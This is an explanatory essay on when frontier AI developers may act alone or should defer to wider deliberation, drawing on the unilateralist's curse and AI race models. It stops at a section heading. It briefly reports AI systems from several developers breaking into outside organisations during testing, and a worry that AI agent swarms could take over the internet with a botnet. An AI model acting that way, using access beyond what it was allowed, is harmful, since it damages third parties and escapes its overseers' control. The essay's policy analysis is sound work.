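# Unilateral and deliberative decisions about advanced AI under competitive pressure

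## What is being decided, and by whom?

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the world's most capable AI systems. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their leaders decide when to start training a new system, how to test it and whether to sell it. These decisions affect many people besides their customers, because the same systems that write software can also break into computers.

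On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next training run by at least six weeks (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also asked Congress for a law to slow the whole industry without stopping it, which he calls pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes his company's own steps as "voluntary and unilateral". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Anthropic's announcement, instead proposed shared safety standards for developers and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

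A unilateral decision is a choice that one actor or small group makes without the agreement of the others it affects. A deliberative decision comes from a process in which affected people, or their representatives, exchange reasons and have a say in the outcome. An Act of Congress passed after open hearings is at least roughly deliberative. A pact among the chief executives of five AI companies is less so, since most of the people it affects have no part in making it. The question is when a few people inside these companies may act on their own judgement, and when they ought to defer to a wider process.

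### Three kinds of unilateral choice

The word "unilateral" covers going ahead alone, holding back alone and imposing an outcome on others. These are worth distinguishing because an argument that works for one often fails for another.

Founding an AI company, starting a training run and releasing a model are all ways of going ahead. The risk falls largely on bystanders. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the break-ins that developers admitted to in the second half of 2026: OpenAI's system got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic's Claude into three organisations, Google's Gemini into three companies and Meta's Muse into one. These happened during testing, which most people would think of as internal. The damage was small, but in an earlier essay from September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that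 within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

How far a developer can undo such a step depends on how it released the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Nor can it make competitors forget that a method works. A single developer can bring a system into existence even if four others decline to build it. Going ahead also changes what other developers do. Amodei concedes that being in front "also accelerates the field", and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example draws others into racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as well as towards better safety practice.

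When a developer holds back instead, it is the first to lose, in revenue and market position. Patients and others who would have gained from the technology lose too; Amodei writes that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a less careful rival takes the developer's place, everyone is exposed to the risk again. A company can end a delay whenever it likes, although it may not regain its position. Holding back also seldom determines the outcome. Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that Anthropic could arguably have released a product before ChatGPT but chose to wait, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. A developer's refusal does determine the outcome when nobody else can yet build the technology, but only for as long as its lead lasts.

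Imposing an outcome means using an advantage to determine what everybody else may do. The extreme case, still hypothetical, is a pivotal act, in which one group permanently prevents others from building dangerous AI through a single action. Everyone would bear the risk, including those who would have refused it, and because the act is meant to be permanent, no one could reverse it. Export controls on advanced chips are a much milder case. One government uses them to limit what companies in another country can build, but a later government can lift them, and they slow a rival more than they stop it. Asking Congress for a law does not impose an outcome, because Congress can refuse.

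### The insiders and what they know

Insiders are the leaders, board members and researchers of AI developers, who hold information and powers that outsiders lack. The leaders' powers are the easiest to see in use. By Constantin's account, Anthropic's management has taken three steps that needed no outside permission. It has suspended general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than a hundred others to follow. It has barred the company from using any model that advances the frontier for research on future models until 14 days after training.

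A board can usually dismiss a chief executive, which gives it at least a formal check on the executive's power. Researchers have less formal power, but they can object, resign and talk to the public. OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned the same month that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade, and that the head of alignment science at Anthropic echoed him.

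The main thing insiders know that outsiders don't is what unreleased models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable systems in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, so public debate tends to rely on old information. Insiders also learn about accidents first. Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins in September, four months after they happened and only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Outsiders may struggle to verify even a public announcement. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter asked whether anyone could tell Anthropic's delay from a natural lull between training runs. Another replied that a fake delay would probably provoke a whistleblower, which is a reasonable guess but still depends on an insider speaking up.

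Insiders' knowledge is incomplete, though. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Insiders at one developer also lack inside knowledge of the others.

Some of the most important inside information concerns recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In the full form that Martin describes, the models would no longer rely on human adjustments. Nobody claims this has happened, but there is evidence of a partial version. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated the models' ability to do well-specified tasks was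 improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI explained much of the change. METR's estimate is better evidence than a company's own word, but it reached the public because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, as distinct from the ability to make it well. A surgeon may understand an operation far better than the patient does, but still needs the patient's consent. Similarly, an insider could be correct about the risks of advanced AI without having the right to impose them, or could have full formal authority and still be wrong. Epistemic humility concerns the ability to decide well. It means giving proper weight to the chance that one's own judgement is mistaken, especially when informed people disagree, as they plainly do here. Amodei holds that the right choices can make the risks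 "very small", while Mowshowitz finds the standard that Anthropic calls the top "woefully inadequate".

### How close the developers are

The leading American AI companies have models of nearly equal capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By 23 October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had matched Fable 5.1, and Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The newsletter's 11 November issue reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Two weeks later, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) showed OpenAI tied with Anthropic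 again at 174.

The lead also changes quickly on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard that the companies cite. Google took first place on 28 October with Gemini 4 Carbon, at 59 points, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Fable 5.2 passed it in November with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, called the latest frontier model, though he complained that it had become less useful in several ways. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

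Most estimates of the Chinese lag fall within or close to that range. ChinaTalk cites an average of about seven months from Epoch AI but suggests adding two more, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies wait longer to release their best models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

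China looks closer to the US when the gap is measured in percentages. In July ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap had shrunk to 6 per cent in June, from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. These figures need not contradict the estimates in months, because a few points can represent half a year of work where scores bunch near the top of a test. The lag in months is more useful for deciding whether to wait, since a delay is also measured in months.

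Open-weight models need separate consideration because nobody controls who uses them. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of them score about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one such model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. If the lag between open and closed models holds, a developer that withholds a dangerous capability keeps it out of general circulation for about half a year.

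Followers stay close partly by using the leaders' own work. American companies have roughly 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported in ChinaTalk. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, closes about half of that gap. A careful developer can therefore influence a rival's pace as well as react to it.

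Financial pressure adds to the pressure from rivals. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, and Martin thinks the market's likely reaction gives companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even when their leaders sincerely want to. He compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down without assurance that the other will not exploit it. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). When each developer cuts precautions because others might, the result is a race to the bottom. Amodei says Anthropic exists partly to start a race to the top, in which one developer's good practices push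 others to adopt them.

### Two worries

The case against leaving such decisions to insiders holds even if every leader of a frontier developer is honest and able. Each has staked a career, and often a fortune, on the premise that building these systems can go well, and people who rejected that premise mostly went to work somewhere else. The group judging the risk is therefore self-selected to favour a reassuring answer. If that answer is wrong, the mistake may be irreparable, and it would fall on billions of people who never agreed to take the risk. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Amodei himself has put the odds of catastrophe at 15 to 25 per cent, though this figure is second-hand. Even at 15 per cent, few people would let a stranger take such a chance on their behalf, however sincere the stranger and however large the possible benefit. Amodei himself grants that "society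 must have a say in how this technology is used".

The case against waiting starts from the fact that several groups can build advanced AI and no agreement binds them. A developer that stops until there is an agreement removes its safety researchers from the contest and loses influence over what customers, recruits and legislators come to expect. The developers that continue will tend to be those that worried least, so the caution of the others could increase the danger for everybody. Amodei argued in September that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, insists that democracies must lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts", a claim 80,000 Hours quotes in order to dispute.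 The technology keeps advancing during the debate, and on this view a decision to wait also harms people.

Few advocates of getting ahead before slowing down have said how large a lead would make it safe to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington and got no clear number. She suspects that the implicit answer is always "larger", in which case the argument for getting ahead first would apply no matter how large the lead became.

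The two worries apply differently to the three kinds of choice. The worry about taking a gamble is strongest when one actor can act alone and nobody can reverse the result, as with publishing a model's weights or carrying out a pivotal act. The worry about ceding the field to rivals applies to holding back, and it is strongest for a developer whose rivals are close behind and plainly less careful. Both worries apply to a company that trains a more dangerous system because it distrusts its competitors, since the first is a reason not to train the system and the second is a reason to train it.

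## Why do well-meaning people who act on their own judgement act too often?

If developers each decided alone, they would as a group take harmful actions too often, even if they all cared only about the common good and their estimates of risk were unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard version of this argument, which is not specific to AI, and introduces it with three invented cases. In the first, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others prepare defences or build a weapon. Most of the group want to keep quiet, but one mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. In the second, a sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and one player decides it would be more fun to tell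 him. In the third, any one of twenty advanced nations can cool the planet by emitting sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree.

In all of these cases, the most optimistic person (or country) decides for everyone, because the others can decline to act but that doesn't stop anyone else. The more actors there are, the further the most optimistic of them is likely to be from the truth. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for an initiative to be taken too often when each of several well-meaning actors can take it alone.

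The clearest real example from Bostrom and colleagues is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. A less clear example is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy let a security elite control policy. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism at the time, and all four had chosen to keep it secret. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publication did harm.

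### The model

Suppose N actors can each carry out an initiative whose true value to the common good is V, which is positive if the initiative makes the world better off. Each actor knows only its own estimate of V, which is V plus an error. The error is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other actors' errors. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The initiative happens if at least one actor goes ahead, and it makes no difference which one.

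Suppose V is negative. An actor then goes ahead by mistake if its error lifts its estimate above zero, which happens with probability p. All N actors refrain with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This probability approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors can never be large enough to make a bad project look good.

Suppose V = −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes ahead when its error exceeds +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, each as competent as the single actor, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. With ten, it is 82 per cent.

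Misjudgements are less likely to stop a good project than to start a bad one. If V = +1, each of five actors has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly declining, but the project fails only if all five decline, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Other actors can make up for one who is too cautious, but not for one who is too bold.

This problem is closely related to the winner's curse in economics, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win the auction and so overpay. Bostrom and colleagues also contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. In a unilateralist situation, however, the outcome depends on the highest single estimate, which becomes less reliable as the group grows.

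This problem gets worse when a project is harder to judge. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a single actor launches the −1 project 31 per cent of the time, and at least one of five does so 84 per cent of the time.

### Raising the bar

The actors can prevent much of the damage without talking to each other if they all demand stronger evidence. Suppose each of five goes ahead only when its estimate exceeds about 0.83. An actor then goes ahead with the −1 project only if it overestimates the project's value by more than 1.83, which happens about 3.4 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so falls back to 16 per cent, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead about 98 per cent of the time.

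Five actors with this bar do better than one actor without it, who would launch the good project only 84 per cent of the time. Five independent assessments of a project contain more information than one, and with the bar an actor goes ahead only if their assessment is strongly favourable.

The figure of 0.83 is specific to a project worth −1, but real actors don't know V. Bostrom and colleagues therefore calculate the bar that gives the best average result over many projects whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best bar is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. The table compares this last bar with other ways for five actors to decide.

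| How five actors decide | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One of them, picked in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only above 0.83 | 16% | 98% |
| Each acts only above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All average their estimates and act on the result | 1% | 99% |

Bostrom and colleagues derive the principle of conformity from this. When any one actor can settle the matter, someone acting for the common good should act alone less readily than their own judgement suggests. They should hold back just enough that, if everyone did the same, the group would stop acting too often. "Conformity" is a slightly unfortunate word, since following the principle doesn't require people to think what others think or do what most others do.

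### Three routes to conformity

The most obvious remedy is collective deliberation, in which the actors share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. The last row of the table shows why this is attractive. But an actor may be unable to reach the others, or may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as with the HIV scientists, who could not consult widely without giving the secret away. And people who have heard all the same evidence often still disagree.

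In the second route, which Bostrom and colleagues call meta-rationality, an actor corrects its own estimate of a project's value without communicating with the others. Its choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others presumably looked at the project and thought it was bad. The actor should therefore estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has declined, and go ahead only if the estimate is still favourable. Careful bidders do something similar at auctions when they bid less than they think an object is worth.

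*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, analyses this problem using game theory and a simpler model. Each scientist gets a yes or no signal about whether to publish, and the two answers are equally likely to be right beforehand. Suppose there are five scientists, each signal is right 75 per cent of the time, and one scientist gets a yes. The odds are three to one in favour of publishing on that evidence alone, but 27 to one against if the other four all got a no. So a rational scientist who expects colleagues to follow their own signals would keep quiet. But if everyone reasons this way and keeps quiet whatever their signal, their silence is no evidence against publishing, and a scientist who gets a yes should trust it.

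Scientists can escape this loop if each one with a yes publishes only some of the time, at random. With fifteen scientists, and equal harm from either mistake, the right frequency is about 15 per cent. The post concludes that rational unilateralists avoid the inevitable disaster of naive ones but are still "rather lousy". Fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful paper 99 per cent of the time. Fifteen rational ones would still publish it about 43 per cent of the time, and would fail to publish a beneficial one about 18 per cent of the time. Their average error rate is 30 per cent, which is worse than the 25 per cent for a single scientist. A majority vote among the fifteen would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

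Silent caution works much better in the first model because estimates there come in degrees, so an actor can wait for a strongly favourable one. An actor who has only a yes or a no can't be selective in this way. Most real judgements probably fall between the two.

People also probably don't make the correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) tabulates experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which buyers made offers to better-informed sellers. When a rational buyer would have allowed for the winner's curse and offered about 3, people offered 3.78 on average. In a version where the same mistake leads buyers to offer too little, the rational offer was about 1 and people offered 0.74. When no correction was necessary, they offered 2.03, almost exactly the right amount. So they could judge value well enough but failed to account for what a successful offer would imply. Companies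 bidding in American federal auctions did much better, according to a 2003 study by Hendricks and others that the forum post cites. But those companies bid professionally, whereas nobody has had much practice at deciding whether to release a dangerous technology.

The third route is moral deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought." An actor keeps its own opinion of the project but hands over the decision. Almost any rule for handing it over will do, even one that lets the tallest person decide. The tallest person is no more likely to be too optimistic than anyone else, whereas the person who volunteers to act usually is. Armstrong (2012) offers some mathematical support in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. He proves that when identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is stable,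 meaning that none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. But he adds that they could plausibly do better if they had different roles. The fifteen scientists, for example, would make fewer mistakes if fourteen of them stood aside.

Nobody is likely to adopt the tallest-person rule, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest more realistic ones:

- Defer to existing laws and customs, where these would prevent the problem if everyone deferred to them.
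- Promote a majority vote among those able to act, and accept the result.
- If a vote is impossible, imagine one, and go ahead only if you think a majority would be in favour.

An actor who cannot talk to the others can still follow the first rule or the last. The imaginary vote relies on guessing other people's views, and people tend to overestimate how many agree with them. Bostrom and colleagues think it still helps a little, provided the most optimistic actors know they are on the optimistic side. Existing laws work less well when a decision has worldwide effects and each country makes its own law, because the most permissive country then determines the outcome and the curse recurs between governments.

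It is hard to decide who should have a vote. A vote among those able to act is easy to organise, but it leaves out people who could have acquired that ability and chose not to because they thought the project was a bad idea. This is a serious problem for any vote among frontier developers, whose leaders are people who chose to acquire it. Such a vote also leaves out everyone else who lives with the consequences. But outsiders may lack the information they would need, and in the HIV case nobody could inform them without publishing the secret. Bostrom and colleagues are also unsure whether to include an actor who wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

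### Shared errors, mixed motives and vetoes

In the model, actors make independent mistakes. But people who trained in the same places, read the same papers and run similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the variance in each actor's error is common to all five, at least one of them launches the −1 project about 41 per cent of the time instead of 58, so the curse is weaker. But a majority vote now wrongly approves the project about 11 per cent of the time instead of 3. If the errors were identical, the five would behave like one person, and the chance of a mistake would be 16 per cent with or without a vote.

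A commenter under another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, describes the problem well. If 90 per cent of a population take their opinion from one guru, then agreeing with the guru looks like joining a consensus, although only one person has done any thinking. For AI companies this cuts both ways. Five developers with a common outlook are less likely to produce one wild outlier than the textbook model implies. They are also worse at correcting each other, and an agreement among them is weaker evidence than five separate opinions would be. (How accurate insiders' estimates are in practice is a separate matter.)

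Mixed motives make things worse for a different reason. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 draft) treats self-interest and optimism as sources of error distinct from the curse, because they can mislead even a lone actor. Suppose the prospect of profit raises each actor's estimate by 1. A single actor then launches the project worth −1 half the time, and at least one of five does so 97 per cent of the time. Assuming good faith therefore makes the argument about AI stronger, because the problem remains even if one accepts everything the developers claim about their intentions.

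Getting groups to act together isn't always desirable either. The 2013 draft gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could bring it down by walking out. The rest of society is better off if each boss acts on his own opinion. The bosses may even believe they are serving the common good, in which case the principle of conformity would help them stay together.

The curse also works in reverse when an initiative needs everyone's cooperation, because any one actor can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the ruler of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, and he stayed dead. The same problem can affect treaties that every signatory must ratify and UN Security Council resolutions, which any of the five permanent members can veto. The arithmetic is the same with the signs reversed.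 If a project worth +1 needs the agreement of five actors, and each refuses whenever its own estimate is negative, at least one will refuse 58 per cent of the time. The most pessimistic actor decides for everyone, so under the principle of conformity, would-be blockers should be less ready to block.

### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if everyone had always followed the principle of conformity, because mavericks opposed by most of their contemporaries are responsible for much of what people now regard as progress. In their 2013 draft, they admit that the principle could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and they call this embarrassing. The published paper omits Galileo but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was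 going. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so an imaginary vote among those officials would have gone against leaking, although a vote that included the American public might not have.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Its list of beneficial unilateralists includes Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm. The post argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things, among other things, already hold people back, and that a general rule in favour of conformity would add another restraint. It also argues that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, so anyone who wants others to hold back should point to a specific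 harm.

Some of these examples are weaker than they look, because the unilateralist's curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about the facts. Tubman's opponents did not share her goal, and one commenter makes the same objection about Ellsberg, whose colleagues were often implicated in what the papers revealed. The demand for specific harms is more persuasive. The mere possibility that somebody is wrong would count against any action, and an actor who has already heard the objections and allowed for them should not have to do so again.

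*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a blog post, suggests that people may already conform about as much as the curse requires, without knowing why. If so, consciously adopting a principle of conformity would make them conform too much. In the model, suppose the five actors are naturally reluctant enough to act only when their estimate of a project's value is above 0.83, and then read the paper and raise that threshold by another 0.83. The chance that they launch the −1 project drops from 16 per cent to about 2 per cent, but the chance that they launch the +1 project also drops, from 98 per cent to 77 per cent.

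Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations for the historical record. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget a larger number who failed. Earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. Or humanity may have been lucky. The 2013 draft compares the history of science to a single large bet on innovation that humanity happened to win, so its many successes don't count as independent evidence. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, they should adopt it only where that deference has gone. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that it has largely gone from science, where careers now depend on being original and first.

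Armstrong (2016) gives a more useful reply in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepting the theory and asking where it matters in practice. Often the curse doesn't matter, because institutions catch the mistakes. A chemist whose software picks out a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even though many competitors are running similar searches, because the drug will go through years of trials designed to detect side effects. Similarly, most new businesses are probably bad ideas, but society gains from letting people try them. Armstrong argues that the curse is dangerous where society has no such protection ready, and he names three such areas: small chances of extreme disaster, activities that governments barely regulate, and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would fall into all three.

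This largely answers the argument from history. Mavericks did well where others could limit the damage when they were wrong. A commenter on the pro-maverick post suggests that some inventions may now be capable of ending human history. Another replies that people in every age could have made that claim, which is true but doesn't rule out that one age will be right.

### Which AI decisions fit the model?

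Releasing a model's weights fits this pattern well. Several developers can each do it alone, and it then matters little which one did, because the developer no longer has any control. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that the decision rests solely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety tests, but since its release other people have produced hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Nobody can undo a mistaken release, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that a developer cannot even make sure that every copy receives a safety update.

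The number of potential releasers is also growing. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Few of those companies could train a frontier model, but the list shows that many well-informed people think open release is good.

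They may be right, since the curse doesn't show that any particular release is harmful. Microsoft's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), notes that open-source software now supports most of the internet. Amodei, in a statement for Anthropic, accepts that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but rejects the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he worries that an attacker with a capable model might quickly produce a dangerous virus that would take years to defend against.

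*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of the choice, shows how far apart sensible estimates can be. Withholding a system delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. On Commey's baseline assumptions, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute for a withheld model in just over a year on average, and ordinary defenders in nearly a year and a half. An immediate release would raise the share with access one year later by 39 percentage points among those adversaries and by 50 points among defenders. The larger gain for defenders seems to favour publishing, but a release would also equip almost all the opportunistic attackers, who have no other way to get such a model, and nobody could take it back. Commey compares four policies, from keeping a model behind controlled access to publishing it with minimal restrictions, and each comes out best under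 some assumptions. Developers who make different assumptions in good faith will therefore disagree about whether V is positive or negative, and the curse does most damage when disagreement is wide.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. By that standard, gpt-oss looked fairly safe. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, but other open models were already about as good. Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but over a series of releases the most optimistic developer sets a new baseline each time, and everyone else can then follow at little marginal risk. The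 curse applies mainly to the first developer to cross a given line, so that developer needs to meet the highest bar.

Training a new model, or selling access to one, fits the unilateralist's curse less well. The developer can still switch the system off, which makes the curse milder, though resources still go to waste and the harm may come before anyone notices. More importantly, the theory assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out, and a developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals rejects that assumption.

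One developer's pause does not fit this pattern. Anthropic's delay was Amodei's own judgement call, and he stressed that no security incident had prompted it, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. If he is wrong, Anthropic loses some time and revenue, but OpenAI and Google can carry on. The principle of conformity therefore gives no reason against pausing alone, even when most other developers keep training. Competition may still give good reasons against a lone pause, such as the risk of losing ground to someone less careful.

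A joint pause is different because any one developer can usually block it by continuing. If five developers each consider a worthwhile slowdown, and each joins only if its own estimate is favourable, at least one will probably stay out, even if all of them mean well. A developer that is the only one refusing should want unusually strong evidence that the other four are wrong.

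## How does a race change the risks developers take?

The unilateralist's curse arises because actors misjudge a risk, but in a race they may take a risk they have judged correctly, because caution would slow them down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this problem, in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each decides how many precautions to take. Every team knows exactly how likely its precautions are to prevent a disaster, so none is too optimistic.

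### Two teams

Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum, μ. It also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

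Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team could do better by cutting its safety to 0.8. Its chance of winning would rise to 68 per cent, and although a fifth of its wins would end in disaster, its expected payoff would rise to 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.54. The other team's payoff would fall to 0.32, so it would cut its own safety in response. The cuts stop at a safety level of 0.5, which is the Nash equilibrium, the point where neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all wins are now disasters, so each team's expected payoff is only 0.25.

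With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams, n, or the hostility between them, e, increases. It rises with μ, the spread of capability, because a team gains less by skimping on precautions when capability varies widely. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster in a few cases.

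| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

### Why knowing more can be worse

More hostility raises the risk or leaves it unchanged in every version of the model. More teams usually raise it too, but can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams but 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

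More surprisingly, information can make teams less careful. In the first row of the table, teams that know nothing all choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that knows its own capability chooses half of that capability, so only the strongest possible team still chooses 0.5. A weak team expects to lose anyway, and its precautions matter only if it wins, so it gives up little by dropping them.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. At e = 1, the second team is willing to drop all its precautions, so the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it leads by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80 per cent of the time. If it leads by 1 or more, it can be completely safe. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability depends on the case, as the last two rows show.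 When μ is large, public knowledge is more dangerous because two teams are more likely to be close together than to both be weak.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much less true of today's frontier developers. Public scorecards often show them almost tied, although they know less about each other's unreleased systems. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race is about as dangerous as it can be when it is close and everyone knows it.

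### Which findings survive in later models

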